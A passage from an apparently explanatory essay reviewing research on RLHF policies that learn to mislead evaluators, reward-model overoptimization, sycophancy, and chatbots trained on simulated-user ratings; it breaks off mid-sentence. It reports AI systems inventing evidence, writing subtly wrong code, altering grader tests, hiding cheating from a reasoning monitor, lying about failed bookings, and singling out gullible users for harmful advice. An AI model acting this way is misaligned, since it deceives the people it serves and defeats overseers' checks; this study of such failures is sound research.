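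The theorem compares the trained policy with the best possible one, not with the policy before training. Suppose that before training, the CUDA agent always stopped after installing the driver. Learning to hide errors would then raise its true value from 1 to 3. A policy can therefore inflate its performance and still improve. Experiments are needed to determine whether training makes answers more convincing without making them more accurate.

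### Reading questions and programs under a time limit

When answers are right or wrong and evaluators accept or reject them, the equation above becomes

share approved − share correct = share wrong but accepted − share right but rejected

Approval can rise even if correctness doesn't, because evaluators recognize more of the right answers. That is harmless, so an experiment also has to measure the false positive rate, the percentage of wrong answers that people accept.

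*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* did this for two tasks, reading comprehension and programming. The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The researchers kept only two of the four options for each question, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The policy, based on the small open model Llama 2 7B, had to choose one and argue for it. The programming task used APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program from the policy, based on Deepseek-Coder 7B, counted as correct only if it passed every test.

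The researchers trained with three different rewards:

- **Task-specific reward model (reading):** learned from 8,525 human verdicts on answers with arguments, written by people or by GPT-4.
- **General reward model (reading):** learned from 38,716 votes in Chatbot Arena.
- **Two simple tests (programming):** a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

The programming reward is a fixed rule because the researchers had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model. They based the rule on a pilot study in which evaluators usually checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own. The rule's results had a correlation of 0.59 with the human evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between one evaluator and another (0.63). They predicted those verdicts better than the program's actual correctness did (0.49).

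Thirty-five evaluators judged the reading answers, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. The researchers had hired more people but dismissed the careless ones, including those who agreed with the model blindly. They paid more for correct verdicts and did not reveal which answers came from the trained policy. Readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, but reading all of it in that time would have required more than 1,200 words a minute, several times a normal reading speed. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on inputs of their choice.

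### What the evaluators accepted

As noted earlier, approval rose while correctness barely changed. The evaluators also made more mistakes in all three settings:

| Reward | Change in approval | Share of verdicts that were wrong | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
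| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a change in difficulty cannot explain the 18.3-point rise in programming or the larger rises in reading. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

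If correctness had stayed exactly the same under the task-specific reward model, the changes in approval and in wrong verdicts in the table would mean that wrongly accepted answers rose by about 11 points as a share of all answers, and wrongly rejected ones by about 5 points. The evaluators were therefore not simply more generous, since they also rejected more right answers. In the other two settings, the same calculation leaves the share of wrongly rejected answers almost unchanged. The task-specific result is worse than what Cai and colleagues found with AI judges, whose ability to tell right from wrong hardly changed when they saw an explanation.

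Error rates rose for most evaluators, so a few gullible people do not explain the result. The share was 71% with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming. The programming result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049), as one might expect with ten evaluators. People also tried no less hard after the model was trained. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for it.

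The evaluators also reported how confident they were. After the model's training, readers were more often 100% sure of wrong answers. Programmers' confidence mostly moved to 75%, perhaps because they knew that solutions to hard problems can contain hidden bugs.

### How the answers misled people

The researchers read the evaluators' comments to see what had convinced them. In the reading task, the policy invented evidence even before training, but some of it was irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, the invented evidence fitted the argument better. In one case, the trained policy supported its answer about academic publishing with a made-up quotation full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The trained policy also picked out real sentences from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even someone who looked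 them up.

The arguments also became more consistent. The untrained policy sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which helped readers notice a problem and reject wrong answers. The trained policy defended one option throughout, which removed that clue, and its remaining reasoning errors were harder to spot.

On programming tasks, wrong programs from the untrained policy typically failed the evaluator's first test. Wrong programs from the trained policy could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, which the policy had never seen. In one pair of wrong programs, the trained policy's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the official tests, while the untrained policy's program passed 58.3% of the official tests. This is not very surprising, because training had rewarded the policy for passing simple tests, and the evaluators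 also wrote simple tests.

The trained policy's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so evaluators had to rely on tests instead of following the logic. This may be a side effect, since the reward did not depend on readability. The programs also contained fewer obvious mistakes, such as reading past the end of a list. That is an improvement, but evaluators had used such mistakes to spot bad code quickly.

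These descriptions, except for the measurements of program structure, come from selected examples. The examples show how people came to accept particular wrong answers, but not how much each tactic contributed to the totals.

To find out whether the reward was responsible, the researchers also trained policies on true correctness, rewarding a reading policy only for choosing the right option and a programming policy only for passing every test. On 160 of the original 250 questions per task, correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. Readers found the arguments unconvincing and often said they were unsure, because the reward did not depend on how well the policy explained itself. Programmers' confidence matched the facts better than before. Reinforcement learning by itself therefore does not make wrong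 answers as convincing as they were with the imperfect rewards.

The researchers then tried to detect the misleading programs from the policy's internal activations, the numbers that the network computes while it processes text. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, on these numbers. A similar probe had scored 99.3% on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a bad program as more suspicious than a good one, so guessing would give 50%. On the RLHF policy, the best probe scored little better than that. A method that detects deliberately trained deception may therefore miss answers that mislead people as a side effect of training. The result doesn't settle whether the policy internally represented its programs as wrong.

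### What the reward model could see

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* describes its training as standard practice that was not designed to make the model mislead people. Three researchers who had planned to build on the reading experiment later examined its code and disputed this description. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that training on users' feedback has had this effect in deployed products. But they argue that the experiment provides little evidence about how often ordinary RLHF with paid raters leads models to mislead.

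The critics found that neither reward model for the reading task received the story during the policy's training. Each received only the question, the two options and the policy's argument, so it could judge whether an argument sounded plausible but could not check quotations against the story. The task-specific model had also learned from human verdicts without access to the story.

The original paper discloses slightly more about this than the critics claim, because an appendix table lists the reward models' inputs and the story is not among them. But the table also omits the story from the policy's inputs, even though the policy received part of it, so a reader could easily have taken both omissions for shorthand.

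The code also shortened every story in the policy's input to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. The critics asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions. It judged that the shortened version lacked the information needed to answer the question in 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples. GPT-4o may misjudge some examples, but it answered more than 90% of the questions correctly when it had the full story.

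These figures put a low ceiling on accuracy. A policy that answered every answerable question correctly and guessed on the rest would be right on about

0.12 + 0.88 × 0.5 = 56%

of questions, unless the wording of the options gave something away. The policy started at about 52%, so it could hardly have become much more accurate under any reward. Flat correctness, which is half of the evidence for a persuasion-like outcome, was almost certain before training began.

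The policy was hardly choosing between answers. When the critics reran the original code, each trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting policy had already chosen B for 88.5% of questions. The policy couldn't identify the right option and wasn't rewarded for finding it, so it could raise its score only by arguing better for whichever letter it produced.

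### The rerun and its limits

The critics then fixed the experiment that used the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They also replaced Llama 2, which cannot read long texts, with Llama 3.1 8B, and had the policy reason before answering instead of answering first and justifying its choice afterward. Accuracy rose from 49% before RLHF to 72% after, and the reward also rose. In the original setup, accuracy had fallen from about 52% to about 50% while the reward increased.

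Their new instructions also described a system that checks quotations against the story and marks them as verified or unverified, and directed the reward model to distrust unverified ones. This gave the reward model a direct defense against invented evidence, one of the original policy's main tactics. The quotation checks may therefore have contributed to the improvement, along with the full story.

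To isolate the effect of the missing text, the critics ran another version with the new model and prompts, but withheld the story from the reward model again and shortened it for the policy. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected given the ceiling, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The critics concluded that reward hacking (their term for reward-model exploitation) had already disappeared.

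This result complicates the critics' own explanation. If missing text alone had caused the original decline in accuracy, restoring the restriction should have brought the decline back. The newer model or the new prompts must have made a difference, but the critics did not test these separately. They argue that either cause would show how fragile the original finding is, which is fair for the decline in accuracy. The two repaired runs used the same model and general method, so comparing them does clearly show that the full story raised accuracy.

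The conclusion that exploitation disappeared depends on the critics' definition, which requires the reward to rise while accuracy falls. The broader definition used here doesn't require accuracy to fall, so the restricted run still counts as exploitation if its reward rose while accuracy stayed near 50%. This definition also fits the original study's claim that people approved more answers although correctness hardly changed.

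The critics did not repeat the human evaluation, so they do not know whether people would have found the restricted policy's wrong answers more convincing than before. They also did not rerun the task-specific reward model or the programming task. They expect the task-specific setup to have the same problem, which seems reasonable because that reward model was never given the stories.

The critics' case against the programming result is weaker. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. A policy might write dense code to fit the limit, which could explain why its programs were hard to read. But most descriptions were complete, and the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if these restrictions explained most of the effect.

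The original researchers replied that they had withheld the story from the task-specific reward model on purpose, because real evaluators with limited time cannot check every answer against a long text. A reward model without the story imitates such evaluators. The researchers added that common training software often truncates text, and that companies without the largest computing budgets may face the same limits. They said they had built flaws into the supervision but had not intended the policy to deceive human evaluators.

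The reply is a reasonable defense of withholding the story from the reward model. Many raters do judge answers without reading the sources, and the researchers deliberately designed the programming reward to reflect how little people test. But even a hurried rater can look up one quotation, and this reward model had no way to look up anything. In an earlier debate experiment that the researchers cite as a precedent, the judges also lacked the full story, but a tool verified quotations for them, and in some versions they heard both sides.

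The reply gives much less reason to shorten the story for the policy. The usual worry about weak supervision is that a capable model will exploit information that its checker lacks. Here the policy usually lacked the answer too, so its behavior was closer to bluffing than to concealing the truth.

### When persuasion pays

The theory and the experiments suggest two conditions under which training favors persuasion over accuracy. The evaluator may be unable to see whether an answer is right, or the policy may be unable to find the right answer. They have different effects on training:

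| | Policy can find the right answer | Policy cannot find it |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator can check** | Being right raises the score | Only a lucky guess earns a high score |
| **Evaluator cannot check** | Being right helps only if it makes the answer look better | Only a better-looking answer raises the score |

The original reading experiment belongs in the bottom right cell, and the critics' repaired version in the top left. The repaired version changed both what the policy could know and what the reward model could check, so the results don't show which change mattered more. They also don't show what happens in the bottom left cell, where the policy reads the whole story but the reward model does not. That case matters most for capable models, which often have sources or skills that their raters lack.

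A policy in that position might still become more accurate, because true answers are often easier to support. The policy can quote real text that fits the question instead of inventing a quotation, and an argument for the right option runs into fewer contradictions. But accuracy would be rewarded only as far as it made the argument more convincing, so a false answer would earn more reward than a true one when it was easier to defend.

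The programming experiment comes closest to this case because the policy could already solve some of the problems and most of the problem descriptions were complete. The reward checked only two simple tests out of an average of 34, and people accepted more wrong programs after training. When the researchers rewarded programs for passing all the tests, correctness improved and people's confidence became more accurate. By their account, only the reward differed between these runs. This is stronger evidence about the effect of what the evaluator can see than the disputed reading results are, although the incomplete reward was a rule modeled on human habits rather than a network trained on human choices.

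The control is also relevant to the critique of the reading task. If the policy trained on true correctness saw the same shortened stories, its improvement suggests that it could still find some right answers, perhaps because the options contained hints. A reward computed without access to the correct answers gave the policy no incentive to find them.

Giving the evaluator more information helps only if the policy cannot change that information. Xu describes experiments in which OpenAI's o3-mini models learned to write code for an automatic grader. When the grader checked only whether the code passed its tests, the models learned to alter the tests, and attempts to cheat reached nearly 80%. Models trained with a grader that penalized this tampering did not cheat. In a follow-up experiment, researchers had a monitor read the model's written reasoning and penalized the model when that reasoning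 revealed an attempt to cheat. The model solved more problems honestly than one trained without the penalty, but it still cheated at times. When it did, its reasoning looked so innocent that the monitor almost never caught it.

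## Do answers that win over a reward model also win over people?

The main test of the comparison with persuasion is transfer, meaning whether an effect learned against a reward model carries over to people. A policy that only raises the reward model's score hasn't persuaded anyone. The human evaluations in the previous section are evidence of transfer, because people accepted more wrong answers from the model after it was trained. In other experiments, the reward model's scores rose but people liked the answers less.

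### Summaries that people came to dislike

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used RLHF to train policies that summarize Reddit posts. Paid labelers preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to those written by the people who wrote the posts 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries. Labelers also rated the trained policies' summaries as more accurate, meaning that the post supported more of what they stated. With this amount of optimization against the reward model, the policies had mostly improved.

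To compare different amounts of optimization, the researchers trained a series of policies against an earlier version of the reward model, each with a different drift penalty. Labelers liked the summaries more after light optimization, but under heavier optimization their approval fell increasingly short of the reward model's predictions. Eventually, higher predicted approval went with lower actual approval. Because the researchers asked people directly, this is strong evidence that what wins over a reward model does not always win over people.

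Reward models can also lose accuracy at ordinary levels of optimization. Stiennon and colleagues' reward models predicted labelers' choices only 62% of the time when both summaries in a pair came from trained policies.

### A curve that rises and falls

Collecting human judgments at many levels of pressure is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of the raters. This reference model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from its labels. The researchers then optimized answers against a smaller model and tracked the reference model's score. It rose at first and later fell, following a different formula for each method:

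- **Best-of-N:** R(d) = d × (α − β × d)
- **Reinforcement learning:** R(d) = d × (α − β × ln d)

R is the gain in the reference score over the starting policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from that policy. α describes how quickly the reference score improves early on, and β how quickly further movement erodes the improvement. (This β is unrelated to the one that sets optimization pressure in the RLHF goal.) Both constants differ between the two methods and can change with the smaller reward model's size and training data.

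For best-of-N, d² is ln N − (N − 1)/N. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the formula gives:

| N | Distance d | Gain in reference score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 8,192 | 2.83 | 0.83 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-N and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The whole gain disappears at twice that distance with best-of-N and at about 2.7 times that distance with reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

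Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, a reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the reference score peaked later and higher. A drift penalty only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

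Later studies found similar patterns. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the reference.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used more recent models. Their reference was a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and smaller models learned from up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The researchers then selected among up to 8,192 answers per prompt and recorded the highest gain in the reference score. In their theory, this gain has an upper limit:

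gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread in the true quality of answers, K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p measures how much of the comparison data is relevant to a new prompt. If p × M is 10, the second term is ln 21, or 3.04. The limit is then at most 2.47σ, and raising K above 3.04 does not increase it.

More comparisons raise the limit slowly. In the experiments, the highest gain rose linearly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. This quantity grows only from 2.53 to 3.55 as M rises from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest reward model, a line in ln M fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. Developers therefore need far more comparisons to apply more pressure without wasting it or doing harm.

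None of these curves measures people's reactions, which limits what they can show about persuasion. If raters overvalue confident prose and the reference model has learned to do the same, answers that exploit this weakness would raise the reference score and count as better. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup misses cases where labelers choose something that only appears to be what they want, citing the robot hand as an example. The curves show only errors that the smaller model makes and the reference model does not. People might also object sooner than the curves suggest, because reward models tend to share errors that people don't make.

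Gao and colleagues add that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so the formulas may not hold for more capable policies. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy. They leave tests with human preferences to future work.

### Length, lists, jargon and vagueness

Some inputs raise model graders' scores even though they contain no answer. Most of what reward models overrate is more ordinary, and people like some of it too.

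Length is a well-known example. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) concluded from experiments on three datasets that RLHF, "to a surprising extent, relies on optimizing response length". Stiennon and colleagues' policies also learned to write longer summaries. Length accounted for about a third of the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's advantage over a model of the same size trained only to imitate human summaries. People therefore liked some of the extra length, perhaps because longer summaries covered more of the post.

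However, the reward model favored longer summaries more than people did. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether other people preferred the edited versions and whether the reward model scored them higher. People preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time, and the largest policy's reward model scored it higher 82.8% of the time. When the edit shortened the summary, those rates fell to 76.4% for people and 62.6% for the reward model. A policy trained against this reward model could therefore raise its score with padding that people would rather see removed.

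In the 2024 study of DPO and similar methods, correcting for length did not prevent the eventual decline and may have made it worse.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models with people on five traits: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote answers to add one trait while changing as little else as possible. Four reward models, trained on the same public collection of preferences, scored the resulting pairs. People judged 100 pairs for each trait, with three judgments per pair. On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority human judgment on 39.4% of pairs.

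The researchers also tried a repair. They retrained the reward models on additional pairs in which the worse answer had the added trait. The results for four of the traits were:

| Added trait | How often reward models chose it | Disagreement with people | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | As often as people | 12.6% | +4.7 points |
| Flattery | Slightly less often than people | 40.6% | +3.8 points |
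| Jargon | Much more often than people | Over 50% | −17.1 points |
| Vagueness | Much more often than people | Over 50% | −22.8 points |

Lists are the clearest example of a preference that models and people share. The models chose the version with a list in about nine pairs out of ten, and people chose it at a similar rate. A policy that learned to use lists everywhere would raise both its score and people's approval, even when prose would explain the subject better.

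Jargon and vagueness produce the opposite result. For both traits, the reward model disagrees with people on more than half the pairs, so a policy that adopted either one to raise its score would probably lose people's approval.

The preference for jargon may nevertheless have come from people. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, raters had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. The answers with jargon may have been better for other reasons. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added jargon to an otherwise similar answer, people were much less inclined to choose it. A reward model can therefore learn from people's choices to favor a feature that does not itself win people over.

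Flattery is harder to classify. People chose the flattering answer in about half the pairs, and the reward models did so nearly as often, but the reward models disagreed with people in 40.6% of pairs. That is only somewhat better than the 50% expected from a judge whose choices were unrelated to people's. General-purpose language models acting as judges chose the flattering answer much more often, in about 75–85% of pairs. Training against such a judge could produce more flattery than these people wanted.

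### When people are the ones being flattered

The people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment read flattery addressed to someone else. Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied people who received advice about their own conflicts or imagined themselves in someone else's (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, 2026).

They first tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the posters' actions 51% of the time on average. Across different kinds of requests, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

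The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute like those on the forum, and read a reply that either endorsed their actions or told them they were wrong. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had modified to be either sycophantic or not. Compared with participants who received the other kind of reply, those who received sycophantic replies felt more "in the right" and were less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship:

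| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use the model again, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, a news report on the study. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

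Neither the reply's tone nor a label saying it came from an AI significantly changed how people judged the dispute or how willing they were to repair the relationship. This suggests that the content of the advice mattered more than its friendliness. Sycophancy had a larger effect on participants who considered the adviser objective. They took the praise as an independent opinion, whereas someone who expected flattery would discount it.

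The study had no neutral condition, so the percentages show the difference between two kinds of advice. Critical replies may have caused some of that difference by making people more willing to apologize. Personal conflicts also have no established right answer. The forum's verdict can substitute for one in the imagined disputes, but nobody had judged the real conflicts in the live chats.

Cheng and colleagues tested the effects of flattery without optimizing a policy against a reward model, so their experiments don't show whether such training produces it. They show that if training does reward this kind of flattery, people will tend to like the result and change their minds. Whether training rewards it depends on the feedback. The earlier evidence suggests that reward models built from paid raters' choices often favor correction, while feedback from users may favor agreement more strongly.

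The different reactions to flattery in the two studies fit that pattern, because Cheng and colleagues' participants were judging advice about their own behavior, or behavior they imagined to be their own. But the kind of flattery also differed. Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten answers effusively praised the user's question, whereas Cheng and colleagues' replies endorsed what the user had done. People may find effusive praise annoying and still like being told they were right.

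### Shared and peculiar faults

These results suggest an explanation for why some exploits work on people and others don't. It is an inference from several studies, and none of them tested it as a whole. Some of a reward model's faults are *shared* with the raters it learned from, such as a dislike of hedging. Others are *peculiar* to the network. The explanation has three parts:

- Moderate optimization pressure mostly exploits shared faults.
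- Heavy pressure increasingly finds peculiar ones.
- As reward models become more faithful to raters, more of the exploitation that remains will resemble persuasion.

The first two parts depend on how common different kinds of answer are. If a reward model misjudges a common style that raters judge correctly, its predictions will conflict with many of their choices, and training will tend to correct it. The error remains if the raters misjudge the style in the same way, because the model's predictions then match their choices. Errors about rare answers also remain, because they hardly affect the training loss.

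As N grows, best-of-N will turn up common faults before rare ones. A style that appears in 20% of a policy's answers has a 59% chance of appearing at least once in four draws. An answer that appears on average once in 1,000 draws has a 0.4% chance of appearing in four draws, but a 63% chance of appearing in 1,000. If the reward model greatly overrates this rare answer, best-of-N will select it whenever it appears.

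The best evidence for the first part is that people accepted more wrong answers from the models after training in the reading and programming experiments. The early rise in approval of Stiennon and colleagues' summaries is weaker evidence, because those summaries also became more accurate. Bharadwaj and colleagues' results count against a strict division by optimization pressure, because the reward models misjudged jargon and vagueness, which are common in ordinary answers, before anyone optimized a policy. A policy might therefore learn some peculiar faults early in training.

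Evidence for the second part is stronger. Stiennon and colleagues observed the decline in people's approval directly, and Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with a reference model. If the explanation is right, fresh comparisons should help to delay the decline, because raters will reject answers that only the network likes. Gao and colleagues calculate what would happen if developers divided training into k rounds and built a new reward model for each one:

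R(d) = d × (α − β × ln d + β × ln k)

If α and β stay the same in every round, this multiplies both the peak distance and the peak gain by k. They did not test this prediction and expect it to fail if the rounds become too short. The prediction also depends on the raters noticing what has gone wrong.

For the third part, it helps to divide the reward into separate components:

reward = quality + shared faults + peculiar faults

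approval = quality + shared faults

If the three components are independent and normally distributed, each contributes to any gain in reward in proportion to its variance. This extends a formula Gao and colleagues give for a reward with a single source of error. Suppose quality has a variance of 4 and each type of fault has a variance of 1. For every point of reward gained, 0.67 comes from quality, 0.17 from shared faults and 0.17 from peculiar ones. Half the gain that doesn't come from quality would also win people's approval, because it comes from shared faults.

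Suppose a better reward model reduces the variance of the peculiar faults to 0.25. Of each point gained, 0.76 now comes from quality, 0.19 from shared faults and 0.05 from peculiar ones. The policy improves more for each point of reward, but 80% of the remaining exploitation also works on people. In this simplified model, approval never falls, however strong the optimization. The decline that Stiennon and colleagues observed must therefore have another cause, such as the rare, large errors described above.

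Developers may also be able to optimize harder against a more faithful reward model. In Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-N, halving β doubles the distance at which the reference score peaks. The policy could then gain more in total from shared faults, even though real improvement made up a larger share of each point gained.

The evidence for this third part is only indirect. Gao and colleagues found that β was smaller for larger reward models, but they did not ask people about the answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues' retraining greatly reduced disagreement between reward models and people over jargon and vagueness, which suggests that developers can remove some of a reward model's peculiar faults. It also slightly increased disagreement over lists and flattery, because the retrained models favored them less than people do. A direct test would train policies against a more faithful and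 a less faithful reward model, then measure people's approval and the answers' correctness at several levels of optimization pressure.

Better human judgments can remove the faults a reward model shares with its raters, but training it to imitate the same judgments more closely cannot. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier summarization project in which labelers rated the policy's summaries highly while the researchers considered them fairly poor. In response, they gave labelers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and sent them regular feedback. Their labelers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). This worked for short summaries that labelers could check against the original post. It would be harder for answers with errors that the researchers could not see either.

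## How does this compare with training against a simulated person?

A reward model predicts a verdict on an answer, so it is an audience only in a partly figurative sense. Some researchers have trained policies against something closer to a real audience, a language model that plays a person and reacts to what the policy writes. These experiments show what a policy learns when its reward comes directly from a simulated listener's reaction, which makes it easier to judge how much of the same behavior RLHF could teach.

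### Simulated users who rate a chatbot

Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users, as a stand-in for the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that OpenAI later used in its GPT-4o update. They built four environments:

- **Therapy talk:** a user struggling with something harmful, such as drugs or theft, asks for advice.
- **Booking assistance:** a user asks for a ticket or a table, but the booking tool returns an error that only the chatbot sees.
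- **Action advice:** an undecided user asks about a risky step, such as skipping medication, and may then take it and report back.
- **Political questions:** a user asks a question that reveals a political leaning.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations for these environments, and each conversation lasted one or two turns. Llama 3 8B usually played the user and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the rating model assigned to each. For example, a 60% probability of 7 and a 40% probability of 9 gave a reward of 7.8.

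The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They applied Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which makes a policy more likely to give replies marked thumbs-up and less likely to give those marked thumbs-down. Unlike RLHF, KTO doesn't need comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. The researchers repeated the cycle with the updated policy until the reward stopped rising.

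The policy, another copy of Llama 3 8B, had already had safety training and at first behaved well in almost every setting. Within a few training cycles, it was encouraging users in therapy conversations to take drugs or steal. When users asked for advice about something they were considering doing, it left out the risks, which made them much more likely to go ahead. When helping with bookings, it claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, tried to talk users out of booking, or carried on as if it had never used the booking tool. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

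The researchers built much of the incentive to misbehave into the environments. The booking tool always failed, and simulated users who took a harmful step had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The results therefore show that a model can learn through training to find and exploit this kind of feedback, even when that conflicts with its earlier safety training, but not how often real users give such feedback.

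### Singling out 2% of users

Most real users probably wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging an addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy-talk users into "gameable" ones, who rated harmful encouragement highly, and others who preferred sound advice. Each conversation began with notes from the chatbot's memory, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to give them harmful advice while behaving normally with everyone else.

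A simple example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that a gameable user gives +1 to harmful advice and −1 to sound advice, and that all other users do the reverse. With 2% gameable users, the average rewards are:

| Policy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Harmful advice for everyone | 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 |
| Sound advice for everyone | 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 |
| Harmful advice only for gameable users | 0.02 + 0.98 = 1.00 |

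Targeting gameable users raises the average reward by only 0.04 across all conversations, but by 2 in conversations with those users. Training therefore strongly favors treating them differently if the policy can recognize them.

This result depends on the policy being able to recognize gameable users. In the example, harmful advice increases expected reward only if the user is more than 50% likely to be gameable, given what the policy has observed. If 2% of users are gameable, reaching that threshold requires a clue over 49 times as common among gameable users as among others. If half are gameable, any clue that is more common among gameable users is enough.

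Williams and colleagues tested weaker clues only in a population where half the users were gameable. In one version, the notes no longer said who was gullible, but gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The policy learned to use the color faster than it had learned to use the descriptions of character. They suggest the word "gullible" may have made the policy more careful at first. In another version, both groups began with identical messages, so the policy could tell them apart only from the conversation that followed. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others. These rates would probably change if gameable users were rarer, and the policy might stop targeting them if the conversation revealed too little about which users were gameable.

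The researchers also asked a policy trained with users of whom 10% were gameable to write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes while describing how to manipulate them. The researchers caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its reply.

### Why some safeguards backfired

A developer might try to prevent this by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training. In therapy talk, this barely reduced the harmful behavior, even when such examples made up as much as 75% of the data. But it did improve the model's results on standard safety tests, where higher scores are worse:

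| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, safety examples added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

A developer who relied on these tests would have released either the model that targeted 2% of users or the model with added safety examples. The first looked no worse than the original because nothing in the tests resembled those users. The second looked much better, although it still encouraged harmful behavior in therapy conversations.

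Williams and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before each round of training. Filtering often helped, but in booking assistance the policy stopped lying about bookings and started discouraging users from making them. One user wondered whether reading subtitles at a film festival would be tiring. After the booking tool failed, the policy agreed that it could be and suggested trying a shorter film before buying a pass. The filter's instructions counted hiding an error from the user as deception, but it often missed this kind of nudging.

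In therapy talk and on political questions, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the policy still became harmful by learning from borderline conversations that the filter let through. This probably happened because filtering didn't change which conversations users preferred. The most indulgent of the remaining conversations still got the highest ratings, so each round of training made the policy more indulgent.

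### Training a prosecutor on a juror's belief

The simulated users rated their satisfaction, which is still close to what a reward model predicts. Wei and colleagues trained policies on persuasion itself, measured as a change in belief. They turned records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey from 1674 to 1913 into 1,221 games, with a fixed list of evidence for each case. They trained on 1,121 games and kept 100 for testing.

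The policy plays the prosecutor and addresses a simulated juror in three rounds. After each round, the juror replies and states a probability that the defendant is guilty. The reward is

reward = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 × format score

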